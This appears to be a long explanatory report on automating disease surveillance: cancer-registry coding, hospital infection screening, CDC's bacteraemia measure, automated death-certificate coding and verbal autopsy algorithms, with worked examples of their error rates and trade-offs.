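Hands and colleagues deliberately accepted false alarms to avoid missing cancers. Without adjustment, the Kentucky model would have missed about 3,700 reportable cancer reports. Giving missed reports more weight in training reduced this to 478, but added about six reports to read for each one caught. Doubling the weight would have caught perhaps another 170, with roughly 50 extra reports to read for each. They stopped at the first weight because they wanted a false-alarm rate below 10%.

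The miss rates are less certain than they look. The Seattle model had already rejected about half of the test reports, and nobody had read them. The researchers labelled all of these reports non-reportable, so any cancer the Seattle model had missed among them could not count as a miss for either model.

Registry staff carefully reread 600 of the test reports, including 243 from the rejected group, and found no reportable cancer in those 243. By the rule of three, the true rate of missed cancers in that group could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, a group of about 209,000 reports would contain roughly 2,600 missed reports, far more than the 478 in the published result.

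The rereading also found many errors in the other direction. Of 300 reports labelled reportable, 62 were not. A single registrar had originally sorted the reports quickly, keeping anything that might be a cancer, and the Kentucky model had learned to do the same. It gave the same wrong label to 61 of the 62.

The researchers read 30 of the model's 478 apparent misses and found nothing reportable in 26 of them. The four real misses were all rare conditions, such as an unusual head and neck cancer. The model missed about one in 10,000 reports linked to breast cancer and one in 2,000 linked to lung cancer. Its miss rates were highest for uncommon sites such as the tongue, mouth and gums.

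### Larger language models

A model that can use more of a report's context might code more histologies. One candidate is *Path-BigBird*, a transformer trained from scratch on a collection of 2.77 million pathology reports from six SEER registries. Hanson and Hsu report that it scored a macro-F1 of 0.37 for histology, compared with 0.33 for the network in use. A smaller change that made the model attend to whole phrases, such as "non-small cell carcinoma", reached 0.41. All three scores are low because macro-F1 weights rare and common histologies equally.

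General-purpose language models might do better on rare cancers, since they can draw on medical text from outside the registries. Hands and colleagues consider them promising but note that privacy rules are an obstacle, that registries lack suitable computers, and that there is no practical way to check for invented answers across large numbers of reports. A registry would have to buy its own hardware or reach a data agreement with an outside company.

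The British Columbia Cancer Registry uses small language models and a large one to sort reports into broad tumour groups, which reportedly reduces manual review by 60% to 70%, or an estimated 900 hours a year. Choosing a broad tumour group is much easier than choosing one of 599 histologies, as the American system does, so the two systems' results can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would give both systems the same reports and codes, require 97% accuracy from each, and count how many reports each could finish.

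Such a system would also need a reliable way to abstain. *Large multimodal model-based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence* found that a large model's accuracy rose as the researchers discarded its less confident answers. The pattern was clearer for spread to the lymph nodes than for tumour grade, on which the model made few errors anyway.

### What registrars still do

Registrars code the reports on which the model abstains, about three-quarters of the total. The screen shows up to three suggested codes for each field, in order of confidence. The SEER manual warns that the scores beside them are not probabilities and that all the suggestions may be wrong, so the registrar has to read the text. If a report describes two separate cancers, the registrar tells the software to create a record for each.

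A coded report is only one part of a case. A patient with lung cancer might have a biopsy, then surgery, then a second opinion from another hospital, each with its own report. The registry has to combine these reports and the hospital's summary of the diagnosis and treatment into one tumour record. If the patient later develops another tumour in the same lung, someone has to decide whether it is a new cancer or the old one returning.

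In the 2023 workflow, software could link a report to an existing tumour if the site, histology, laterality and dates matched. If the model codes the wrong site, it can prevent a match and make one cancer look like two. Each registry applies its own rules to reports that don't match, and a registrar may have to decide whether they describe a new case.

The model also codes each report separately, although the next report on the same tumour may contain the missing information. ORNL's *Autocoding Cancer* (2023) describes a newer Oak Ridge network that works on the whole case, and SEER expected such a version to raise the share of reports coded automatically. The December 2025 manual still describes coding by individual report, but registrars can view up to five reports on the same specimen side by side, with the differences highlighted, and code them together.

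## Infections acquired in hospital: reviewing only the high-risk patients

Cancer registries use software both to discard reports and to code them, but hospitals that automate part of their infection surveillance usually use it only to rule out patients who are very unlikely to have an infection. Infection-control staff read the charts of the remaining patients.

Hospital staff look for several kinds of infection, including surgical-site infections, which develop where a surgeon has operated, and bloodstream infections, in which bacteria or fungi enter the blood. Some bloodstream infections start at a central line, a tube left in a large vein to give drugs or fluids. American hospitals report these infections to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), which the CDC runs. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays less to hospitals with the worst results, so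 reviewers' decisions can cost their own employers money.

### Reading charts for infections

A positive blood culture shows that bacteria are in the blood but not how they got there. Before attributing the infection to a central line, staff have to rule out other sources, such as an infected wound or the urinary tract.

*Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* describes how Stanford Health Care selects and reviews possible cases. Software flags patients who have been in hospital for 48 hours, have had a central line for at least three days and have a positive blood culture. An infection preventionist, a specialist in stopping the spread of infection in hospitals, reads the chart and applies the NHSN criteria. A lead preventionist then evaluates the case. If the two disagree, they take it to a larger group that includes the medical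 director or a deputy.

Infection preventionists spend about a quarter of their time on surveillance, according to *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure* (Schrank and Madaline, 2025). *Automated Identification of Surgical Site Infections From Electronic Medical Records* notes that hospitals still check only a small proportion of operations for infection, because reading charts is slow and expensive.

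The results also depend on the reviewer. Schrank and Madaline describe a review process that differs between hospitals and suffers from inexperienced reviewers and subjective assessments. Several statewide studies found that hospitals had reported far fewer central-line infections than they should have.

Careful staff can still miss infections. The German study *Semi-Automated Retrospective Surveillance of Surgical Site Infections (sAReS-SSI)* compared an algorithm with bedside surveillance on three orthopaedic and trauma wards. The bedside staff found 65 infections, and the algorithm found 61 of them. When the researchers rechecked the patients the algorithm seemed to have flagged wrongly, 10 turned out to have real infections. Of the 75 known infections, the staff had therefore found 87% and the algorithm 95%. The staff's decisions were clearly an imperfect reference standard, although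 the recheck could only improve the algorithm's score, and nobody knows how many infections both methods missed.

### How the software rules patients out

*Evaluation of a multifaceted implementation strategy for semi-automated surveillance* (Brekelmans, Hopmans and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. Software selects the operations to monitor, extracts data from the hospital's electronic records and classifies each patient as having a high or low probability of infection. Staff read the charts of the high-probability patients and decide which ones have an infection. The software registers everyone else as "no infection".

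The algorithm searches routine data for signs of infection. A patient with a deep infection around a new hip will probably return to hospital, have samples cultured, take antibiotics for a long time and perhaps have another operation. A patient whose records show none of these probably has no deep infection. The algorithm may also flag someone who needed antibiotics for pneumonia, but a reviewer can determine from the chart whether the hip is infected.

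*Validation of a semiautomated system for surveillance of surgical site infection* (Shitrit, Mudrik and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on 675 caesarean sections at an Israeli hospital. Staff had already read every chart and found 40 infections.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High probability, chart goes to staff | 39 | 102 | 141 |
| Low probability, counted as uninfected | 1 | 533 | 534 |
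| Total | 40 | 635 | 675 |

The algorithm would have spared staff 79% of the charts and missed one infection. Its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 83.9%.

Missed infections distort the reported rate, while false alarms only add charts to review. If the algorithm had flagged twice as many uninfected women, staff would have read another 102 charts, rejected them all and reported the same infection rate, still reading 64% fewer charts than before. If its sensitivity had been only 80%, it would have missed eight infections, and the reported rate would have fallen from 5.9% to 4.7%. Nobody would have noticed the error, so designers accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

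A single evaluation leaves sensitivity quite uncertain because infections are rare. With 39 of 40 infections found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99.6%. An audit of 100 low-probability charts would have had only about a one-in-five chance of finding the missed infection.

### Moving an algorithm between hospitals

Much of the European work on these systems comes from a network called Providing a Roadmap for Automated Infection Surveillance in Europe (PRAISE). It began in 2019 with research funding and has continued without it. Its members include hospital specialists, epidemiologists and software developers.

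PRAISE advises choosing infections that are common or severe, easy to detect in accessible data, and preventable. It also warns that systems built separately by each hospital can reproduce the reporting differences seen with manual review, as *A new method for near real-time, nationwide surveillance of nosocomial COVID-19* explains. PRAISE's guidance on surgery, *Automated surveillance for surgical site infections (SSI) in hospitals and surveillance networks*, covers four purposes of surveillance and describes existing systems, so that a hospital can judge whether one would suit its needs and data.

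Hip and knee replacements are a good place to start automated screening because surgeons perform many of them, few patients get an infection, and hospitals treat suspected infections in fairly standard ways. Brekelmans and colleagues report that in earlier validations at Dutch hospitals, an algorithm found 93% to 100% of deep infections and cut the number of operations that staff had to assess by about 95%.

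That range matters if anyone compares the hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each have 30 deep infections after the same number of operations. If the algorithm's sensitivity is 100% at the first hospital and 93% at the second, the first would report 30 infections and the second about 28. The second would look slightly safer only because its algorithm missed more infections.

*External validation of semi-automated surveillance algorithms for deep surgical site infections* tested two algorithms, developed on Spanish and Dutch data, on 225 bowel operations at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Both used admissions, deaths, reoperations, scans and antibiotic prescriptions, and one also used laboratory cultures. The algorithm without cultures had the higher sensitivity, at 97.6%, and fitted the hospital's clinical practice better. The confidence interval, 87.4% to 99.6%, is consistent with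 one missed infection in 41. Extra data can make an algorithm less accurate at a new hospital if doctors there do not produce the data in the same way. For example, an algorithm that requires a positive culture will miss infections that surgeons treat without sending a sample to the laboratory.

*Semiautomated surveillance of deep surgical site infections after colorectal surgeries* (Verberk, van der Kooi and colleagues, 2023) corrects the performance table in the group's original multicentre study. Comparisons of algorithms for bowel surgery should use the corrected results.

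Some infections never appear in the hospital's data. The German algorithm, for example, links infections treated at a hospital to earlier operations at the same hospital, so it would miss a patient who has surgery at one hospital and goes to another with an infected wound.

The Dutch programme handles these differences by letting each hospital build its own system to a common protocol. A hospital may change the algorithm if it lacks some of the data, as long as performance stays within set limits. More hospitals can therefore use the method, but each has to validate its own version.

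Brekelmans and colleagues followed the first five hospitals from April 2022 to June 2023. All five had committed to the project, but only one finished, after 240 hours of staff time. The others had trouble extracting and validating data, deciding who was responsible for what, and getting enough help from their IT departments.

Spending 240 hours could still be worthwhile for a large hospital. If it performs 1,000 of these operations a year and each chart takes 15 minutes to read, reading 95% fewer charts saves about 240 hours a year. A hospital that performs 200 operations a year would need about five years to recover the time, without counting maintenance.

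### Language models on the same charts

A language model can read doctors' notes, which algorithms based only on prescriptions and readmissions don't use. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, on surgical-site infections at Stanford. It found every infection and cut manual screening by 66%, but its specificity was only 69.4%.

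If the model cleared 66% of charts, then by those figures about one in seven of the charts it passed to staff contained an infection. In the Israeli study, more than one in four did. The operations and infection rates differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the language model did not clearly save more work than a much simpler algorithm. Its perfect sensitivity is also less reassuring if the test included few infections.

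More capable models may produce fewer false alarms. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on 70 invented cases covering five types of infection. With a standard prompt, the model applied the NHSN definitions correctly to 55 of the 70 cases (78.6%). More structured instructions improved its accuracy.

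Real charts could be harder or easier to assess than these cases. The researchers supplied complete, well-organized information, whereas a real chart can run to hundreds of pages and omit something important. But they also included difficult borderline cases, which may be less common in practice. For now, both studies provide more support for using a language model to choose which charts staff should read than for letting it decide which patients have an infection.

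### Counting blood cultures instead

The autism network eliminated most of its expert review by changing the case definition, and the CDC is now trying something similar with bloodstream infections. Its new measure, hospital-onset bacteraemia and fungaemia, counts cases of bacteria or fungi in the blood, whatever the source.

The CDC's *Bacteremia & Fungemia Surveillance Module Protocol* (2026) defines an event as a laboratory identifying a bacterium or fungus in blood taken on or after the fourth calendar day of a hospital stay. The software excludes common skin bacteria, which often get into a sample by accident. It also excludes an event if a matching organism appeared in blood taken in the emergency department or during the first three days of the stay. A patient can have only one event per stay.

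The CDC's software collects the data from hospitals' electronic records each month and applies the rules centrally. This surveillance is fully automated, and hospitals can't enter these events by hand.

| | Central-line infection | Hospital-onset bacteraemia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | Those with a central line | All inpatients from the fourth day |
| What counts | A bloodstream infection with no other identified source | A positive blood culture, with a few exclusions |
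| Who decides | Staff at the hospital | CDC software |
| Affects Medicare's infection penalties in fiscal 2027 | Yes | No |

The new measure covers many infections that the older one leaves out. Schrank and Madaline estimate that central-line infections now make up only 20% to 30% of the bloodstream infections that patients get in hospital. The rest include infections that start in the gut, the lungs or an ordinary drip in the arm. Each drip carries very little risk, but hospitals use so many that drips may cause about half of all catheter-related bloodstream infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common and dangerous bacterium.

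A simple rule also removes disagreements between chart reviewers. Aghdassi, van der Werff and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital-onset bacteraemia and fungaemia as a novel automated surveillance indicator*, applied a similar PRAISE definition at four European university hospitals. The hospitals each wrote their own software, using several programming languages between them. When the researchers ran all the versions on the same data, they found identical numbers of events, a level of agreement that chart reviewers would be unlikely to reach.

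Software can apply the rule correctly and still misclassify a patient. Suppose a woman arrives with an early bloodstream infection and a slight fever, but her doctor doesn't order a blood culture until the fourth day. The software will count the infection as acquired in hospital. A reviewer who read her notes might realise that she already had it when she arrived.

Whoever writes the rule must also make choices that a reviewer would otherwise make case by case. The European definition starts on the third calendar day and counts common skin bacteria if two cultures taken within two days contain the same kind. Events involving such bacteria made up 15% to 28% of the total at the four hospitals. The American definition starts a day later and excludes these bacteria, although the CDC plans to measure them separately. Two countries using different definitions could therefore publish different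 rates even if their patients were equally safe.

Differences in local data also remain. Brekelmans, van der Kooi and colleagues (2026), in *National automated surveillance of hospital onset bacteraemia and fungaemia*, tried to apply the European definition to a Dutch database of antibiotic resistance. Only 64% of the blood samples with bacteria or fungi had an admission date, which the software needs to determine whether an infection began in hospital. The software accurately identified infections with more dangerous organisms, but the number involving skin bacteria varied with laboratory policy. The database contains only cultures tested for resistance, so a real case can be missed if a laboratory tests just one of two matching samples.

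As of March 2026, the CDC was testing its measure at selected hospitals and described the definitions as provisional (*NHSN Bacteremia and Fungemia Module*). Other hospitals can start reporting voluntarily in 2027, according to the CDC's *NHSN eNewsletter* (2026).

### How many of these infections could hospitals prevent?

The main dispute is whether hospitals can prevent many of the infections that the new measure adds. The best evidence comes from a study by Surbhi Leekha and colleagues, which both sides cite in Schrank and Madaline's article. Experts rated nearly 1,800 events at 13 American hospitals, excluding those caused by common skin bacteria. They considered 36% preventable, but only 19% very likely to be preventable.

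Supporters of the measure emphasize that existing surveillance did not cover 39% of the preventable events, or about 14% of all events. Hospitals could have prevented these infections but were not required to count them, which is a good reason to start looking for them. Critics can reply that the measure also counts nearly two events that the experts did not consider preventable for each one that they did.

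Many of the less preventable infections occur in very sick patients. In the same study, 35% of events began in the gut, about a third of them after damage to its lining, which chemotherapy can cause. Patients with very few infection-fighting white blood cells were less likely to have a preventable event. A cancer centre with excellent hygiene could easily have a higher infection rate than a hospital with poor hygiene that treats healthier people.

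*Patient harm events* (Young, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found twice as many hospital-onset events as infections reportable to Medicare. More than 40% of the hospital-onset events were of types with no defined prevention practices. These events may still be preventable, since researchers may have paid little attention to infections that hospitals did not have to report. But a hospital that receives a poor score needs some idea of how to improve it.

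The CDC tries to compare hospitals more fairly by dividing each hospital's event count by the count it would predict for a hospital of that kind. The CDC's *Hospital Onset Bacteremia* lists the factors in the prediction, including the number of beds, patients' ages, length of stay, the share of patients in intensive care and how often doctors order blood cultures. The critics in the 2025 debate assumed no such adjustment, so part of their objection is out of date. But the list does not include cancer treatment or low white-cell counts. The protocol separately identifies events in patients with either, so the CDC could at least analyse those events on their own.

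### What happens when infections cost money

Each year, Medicare cuts fee-for-service payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for harm such as central-line and surgical-site infections. A penalised hospital that receives $200 million in these payments would lose $2 million. The Medicare agency CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) leaves this programme unchanged, so the new measure does not yet affect the penalties.

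Because the penalty depends on rank, a quarter of hospitals will lose money even if all of them improve. Central-line infections have also become rare enough that one decision can noticeably change a hospital's score. If the CDC predicts four infections and staff report four, the ratio is 1.0. If staff decide that one of the four came from the patient's gut, the ratio falls to 0.75. That decision may well be right, but the person making it works for the hospital, and most of the hospital epidemiologists in one survey thought that staff could manipulate the existing measures.

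Penalties may still do some good. Central-line infections fell over the two years after Medicare introduced financial consequences for them in 2008, and supporters credit the incentive. Critics of the new measure warn against shifting attention away from central lines. They note that the national ratio of central-line infections was 45% higher in early 2021, after the CDC had suspended reporting requirements during the pandemic. This is weak evidence, since hospitals were also short of staff and full of COVID-19 patients.

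The semi-automated design limits one kind of manipulation. Software chooses the charts, so staff can't overlook a suspicious one, although they can still interpret it generously. Full automation removes that decision, but a hospital under pressure can still change the data by changing how it treats patients. The critics fear that doctors will order fewer blood cultures, draw too little blood or give antibiotics before taking a sample. All three could lower the reported rate while making it harder to treat an infected patient properly. Biased chart review also distorts the reported rate, but it doesn't usually deprive patients of a test.

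Aghdassi and colleagues found that rates at all four European hospitals rose and fell with the number of blood cultures. A lower rate could therefore reflect either fewer infections or less testing. The pattern doesn't show that testing alone caused the changes, because doctors also test more when more patients are ill.

Adjusting for the amount of testing should reduce a hospital's incentive to avoid tests. Suppose a hospital has 30 events and the CDC predicts 25, a ratio of 1.2. The hospital then orders a fifth fewer cultures and finds 24 events. If the prediction stays at 25, the ratio falls to 0.96 and the hospital looks better than average. If the prediction also falls by a fifth, to 20, the ratio is still 1.2. But a hospital whose poor hygiene causes more infections will also order more cultures, and raising its prediction for that reason would hide some of the harm.

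Schrank and Madaline recommend that hospitals report their use of blood cultures alongside the infection rate, and that Medicare keep the central-line measure until there is more experience with the new one. The CDC already plans to add a measure of blood-culture use. That should help identify a hospital that has sharply reduced its testing, but not one where doctors give antibiotics an hour before drawing blood, since the culture is still done and may grow nothing. The CDC could look for this too, because it collects data on when patients receive their drugs.

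## Causes of death: coded certificates and interviews with families

Infection-control staff can settle a doubtful case by reading the patient's chart, but people who code causes of death usually have much less information. They have a few lines on a death certificate if a doctor certified the death, and may have only an interview with the family, known as a verbal autopsy, if no doctor saw the death.

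In the United States, software now codes most death certificates without anyone reading them. Researchers still disagree about whether an algorithm should interpret a verbal autopsy.

### From a doctor's words to an underlying cause

On the American death certificate, the doctor lists the chain of events that led to the death, starting with the final condition and working back to the one that began it. Other contributing conditions go in a separate space. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient died of pneumonia caused by lung cancer, and that diabetes contributed. All three conditions get codes from the 10th revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which the United States now uses for deaths. A set of rules then selects the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. In this example, the death enters the main statistics under the code for lung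 cancer.

The National Center for Health Statistics, the part of the CDC that compiles these statistics, has been automating the work for a long time. NCHS began developing its first coding programs in 1967. State offices supplied much of the coded data until 2011, when the national centre took over, as CDC's *Nosologists* (2013) describes. (A nosologist is a specialist in classifying diseases.)

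The old programs looked up the doctor's words in a dictionary and passed unfamiliar terms to a person. MedCoder replaced them in June 2022. According to NCHS's *MedCoder*, the system first applies rules and language-processing software to handle variations in spelling and terminology. A machine-learning model trained on several years of coded certificates then assigns codes to common causes. MedCoder still selects the underlying cause with ACME, a set of rule-based decision tables from the old system.

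Popular Science's *Machine learning is finally helping us track COVID deaths faster* (2022) gives the example of a doctor writing "Coronavirus 2019", "SARS-CoV-2" or "Delta variant" on a death certificate. The old system would reject a term missing from its dictionary, while MedCoder can recognize all three as COVID-19.

A program can read a certificate correctly and still give the wrong final cause if the certificate lacks some of the evidence. South Korea's statistics office picks a tentative underlying cause from the certificate, then revises it using administrative data. In *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* (2025), a model matched the tentative cause in 95% of cases but the final one in only 63%.

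### Which certificates still go to a person

MedCoder codes about 85% of death certificates automatically, in less than a day, according to *Implementation of ICD-11 for mortality* (Anderson, 2023). The other 15%, or roughly 465,000 certificates a year given about 3.1 million deaths, need some manual work and take one to two weeks.

The size of the improvement depends on which figure for the old system is right. HHS's *MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's list of its AI systems, says the old programs coded 70% to 75% automatically. NCHS's *Strengthening the Data Infrastructure for Outcomes Research on Mortality* (2023) gives 79% for 2018. MedCoder therefore reduced the manual share by between 29% and 50%. CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death* puts the new automatic share higher, at nearly 90%. These percentages measure how many certificates the software finishes, not how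 often its codes are correct.

MedCoder is designed to reject complex causes of death and those that are frequently miscoded. Unlike the abstaining model at the cancer registries, this rule can also catch mistakes made with high confidence, as long as the software identifies the certificate as one of these cases.

Under NCHS's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), the person who certified the death or the state health officer should confirm any cause on a list of conditions that rarely kill people in the United States. Even an expert coder can't tell from one line of text whether the doctor meant to report such a rare condition.

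People also have to take over when a disease is new. Slides from the FCSM, a US government committee on statistical methods, show that staff at first had to code every COVID-19 death by hand because the software did not accept the new code. In an emergency, doctors under pressure may also describe familiar diseases differently on death certificates. *Real-Time Classification of Causes of Death Using AI* therefore tested Portugal's coding program, AUTOCOD, which had done well in normal times, on periods with unusually many deaths.

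Improving death certificates can help automated coding as much as improving the software. In Peru, the share of underlying causes of death selected automatically rose from 69.6% in 2016 to 78.8% in 2019, and *Automated coding and selection of causes of death in Peru* found that automatic selection was correlated with doctors' use of online certificates.

The next big change in the United States will be the 11th revision of the international codes, which Anderson did not expect before January 2028. Switching to the previous revision took seven years, and revising the software and decision tables took most of the time and money. NCHS plans to code one year's deaths under both revisions. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a sudden rise in a cause of death came from the disease or the new codes. The revised definition of Lyme disease created the same problem.

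### Why overdose deaths take months to count

Drug overdoses were among the hardest deaths for the old system to code. In 2018, it coded only 33% of them automatically, and the rest went into a queue for manual coding, which added a delay of days to weeks.

Certifiers describe drugs in many ways, and there is no standard reference list of illicit drugs. NCHS and the National Library of Medicine therefore built a database that includes synonyms and misspellings found on death certificates. They also wrote rules about context, so that "antibiotic-resistant" does not count as a mention of a drug that contributed to the death. A forensic toxicologist helps staff keep the database up to date.

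The software now identifies drugs before it codes the cause of death. Previously, staff could run the drug analysis only after the year's data were final, almost two years after the earliest deaths. The text of the certificate also contains details that the codes omit. For example, ICD-10 groups fentanyl under the same code as other synthetic opioids.

Even so, overdose deaths reach the statistics much later than other deaths. The table uses 2023 figures from *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025).

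| Weeks after death | All deaths available | Firearm deaths available | Suicides available | Overdose deaths available |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 85.3% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 97.3% | 82.6% | 77.6% | 26.1% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 92.7% | 70.0% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 89.5% |

Overdose figures took 33 weeks to become 95% complete. Most of the delay comes before the manual queue, while a medical examiner or coroner investigates the death and waits for toxicology results. The queue itself adds only one or two weeks. Firearm deaths probably appear sooner because a gunshot wound is usually obvious without a laboratory test.

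Faster coding has not made overdose counts available sooner. For deaths in 2017, before MedCoder, 70.0% of overdose records were available after 13 weeks. For deaths in 2023, only 57.4% were, although the share for all deaths had risen from 94.6% to 99.0%. MedCoder may well have shortened coding time, but investigations or reporting by the states must have slowed by more.

While a death is under investigation, the state may file the certificate with the cause listed as "pending". *Understanding Overdose Data*, from North Carolina's health department, explains that such a death can carry the code R99 until the state updates the record. Until then, the death is included in total deaths but not in overdose deaths.

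Even a small share of pending records can leave many overdoses out of an early count. Suppose a state has 10,000 deaths, of which 300 are overdoses, and 1% of all the certificates are pending. If half of those 100 pending deaths turn out to be overdoses, the state's early count is 250, which is 17% too low. NCHS's *Method to Adjust Provisional Counts of Drug Overdose Deaths for Underreporting* found a similar pattern in data from 2015 to 2017, when each additional percentage point of pending records was associated with a shortfall of about 17% in overdose deaths.

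NCHS corrects for incomplete early counts by estimating what share of deaths each count includes and dividing the count by that share. If a state has reported 500 overdose deaths and similar counts have turned out to be 83% complete, the adjusted figure is 500 / 0.83, or about 602. In a test on data for the year ending January 2017, the adjusted counts for the country and 29 of the reporting areas were within 2% of the counts available nine months later. The adjusted counts for Connecticut and the District of Columbia were still more than 5% too low.

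The correction depends on delays staying similar from year to year. CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts*, with data as of March 2026, warns that some states have unusually long delays and that the adjustment may not fully account for them. A health department could easily credit a new programme for a recent apparent fall in overdoses that was actually caused by a backlog of toxicology tests.

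### When no doctor saw the death

About 45 million of the world's 55 million annual deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, most of them at home without medical attention (Jha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019, *Automated versus physician assignment of cause of death for verbal autopsies*). These deaths often have no certificate to code.

In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer without medical training asks relatives about the dead person's symptoms, medical history and treatment. The interviewer may also write down the family's own account. The World Health Organization's 2016 form for adults has 346 questions. Traditionally, physicians read the answers and assign a cause of death. In the more careful studies, two physicians do this independently, and a senior physician decides if they can't agree.

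Several algorithms can replace the physicians. InterVA uses probabilities set by clinical experts, such as how often a person dying of tuberculosis has a long-lasting cough. InSilicoVA does a related calculation but also estimates how uncertain the result is for each death and for the whole population. It can use InterVA's probabilities or learn its own from deaths with known causes. SmartVA scores how strongly each symptom points to each cause, then adds the scores and ranks the causes.

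### Calculating the probable cause

InterVA's basic method is to start with how common each cause of death is and multiply by the probability of each reported symptom given that cause. Suppose a family reports a long-lasting cough, weight loss and fever. This example uses invented numbers and only three causes.

| | Tuberculosis | Lung cancer | Heart disease |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of deaths, before considering symptoms | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
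| Probability of a long-lasting cough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of weight loss | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of fever | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.1008 | 0.0294 | 0.0005 |
| Final probability | 77% | 22% | 0.4% |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.1307. Tuberculosis is the most likely cause, although heart disease was the most common to begin with.

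The probabilities depend heavily on the starting shares. If tuberculosis caused 5% of deaths and lung cancer 45%, the same answers would give lung cancer a probability of 63% and tuberculosis 36%. An algorithm that starts with the wrong mix of causes can therefore partly reproduce that mix in its results.

Like the naive Bayes programs that code injuries, the calculation counts each symptom as separate evidence. People with advanced tuberculosis may well have all three symptoms, so the probability the algorithm assigns can be too high.

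If the probabilities are well calibrated, adding them up gives more accurate population figures than counting only the most likely cause of each death. If 1,000 families gave these same answers, counting the most likely cause would give 1,000 tuberculosis deaths. Adding the probabilities would give about 771, along with 225 deaths from lung cancer and 4 from heart disease, but it wouldn't show which people had cancer.

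### The randomized trial in India

Jha and colleagues ran the first randomized comparison of physicians and algorithms. Their team included developers of InSilicoVA and researchers from the Million Death Study, a large Indian survey that relies on physicians.

Surveyors visited 117 villages in Gujarat and Punjab and asked about deaths in the previous five years. They included only people who had died before age 70, because physicians often can't identify a specific cause for older people. A laptop randomly assigned 4,651 deaths to physicians and 4,723 to algorithms. The two groups should therefore have had almost the same true mix of causes, so a large difference in the results would have to come from the methods.

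In the physicians' group, two doctors from a pool of 25 independently coded each death. They had the family's narrative as well as the answers to the questions. The form for the algorithms had no narrative, which may have put SmartVA at a disadvantage, since it can use words from the narrative.

The main measure was how closely each algorithm's mix of causes matched the physicians':

concordance = 1 − (sum of the differences in each cause's share) / (2 × (1 − smallest share in the physicians' results))

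If physicians attribute 50%, 30% and 20% of deaths to three causes and an algorithm attributes 40%, 30% and 30%, the absolute differences add up to 0.2. Concordance is 1 − 0.2/1.6, or 87.5%.

The researchers also had physicians code the deaths in the algorithms' group from the same forms, without narratives, which allowed them to compare physicians and algorithms on individual deaths. The table shows both kinds of result.

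| Method | Concordance, adults | Concordance, children | Concordance, newborns | Same cause as physicians, individual adults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InterVA-4 | 80% | 66% | 65% | 53% |
| InSilicoVA with InterVA's probabilities | 77% | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| InSilicoVA with learned probabilities | 66% | 60% | 80% | 31% |
| SmartVA | 57% | 36% | 27% | 47% |
| Naive Bayes | 50% | 51% | 57% | 22% |
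| King-Lu, which estimates only population shares | 44% | 58% | 68% | n/a |
| Physicians, without narratives | 84% | 82% | 91% | n/a |

The algorithms' average concordance was 62% for adults, 56% for children and 59% for newborns. For adults, the best algorithm reached 80%, close to the 84% reached by physicians who had the same forms. No algorithm was best for every age group, and the results for children and newborns are less certain because the trial included far fewer of them.

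Agreement on individuals was much worse. InterVA-4 gave the same cause as the physicians for only 53% of adults, while the two physicians initially agreed with each other on 83%. Pairs of algorithms agreed on an average of 30%.

Some of the mistakes involved causes that should have been easy to identify. Physicians attributed about 6% of adult deaths to road injuries, but InSilicoVA attributed 28% to them with learned probabilities and 7% with InterVA's expert probabilities. The naive Bayes program attributed half of adult deaths to falls, bites and other injuries, compared with the physicians' 7.6%. SmartVA left about 40% without a definite cause.

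InterVA-4 scored well overall but still made large errors. It attributed 8% of adult deaths to ischaemic heart disease, while physicians attributed 17% to it, making it the leading cause by their count. A government using InterVA-4 could estimate cancer deaths fairly well and still spend too little on heart disease.

Jha and colleagues concluded that algorithms were desirable but needed further development and rigorous testing, and that physician coding remained a practical way to measure causes of death. They recommended that any programme using an algorithm also keep the families' narratives, so that physicians could still code the deaths. They also wanted the trial repeated in sub-Saharan Africa, where HIV and malaria cause many more deaths.

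### The case for algorithms

People who favour algorithms argue that physicians are expensive, slow and inconsistent. *Population cause of death estimation using verbal autopsy methods* (2023), which draws on 20 years of field trials in Ghana, records doubts about whether reading interview forms is a good use of physicians' time. An algorithm can code thousands of interviews as soon as they arrive, and it always codes identical forms the same way. Physicians in two countries may interpret the same symptoms differently, which could explain part of the difference between the countries' published death rates.

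Replacing physicians with software would save little money in India. Jha and colleagues put the whole cost at less than $3 per household, of which physicians accounted for about a quarter. Someone would still have to do the interviews, so the saving would be less than 75 cents per household. The physicians could also code part-time in the evenings, so the work did not take them away from patients. The saving could be much larger where doctors are scarcer, but the Ghana researchers point out that many poorer countries also lack people to set up and maintain the software.

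Speed matters more in a system meant to detect epidemics by interviewing families within weeks of a death than in one where interviewers arrive years later, as they often did in the trial.

Consistency is the strongest argument for assigning causes of death by algorithm, but it holds only while a country keeps the same algorithm and settings. Switching InSilicoVA from learned to expert probabilities would have cut its figure for road deaths in the trial by three-quarters. An algorithm can also repeat the same error in every village, while 25 physicians are less likely to share one bias.

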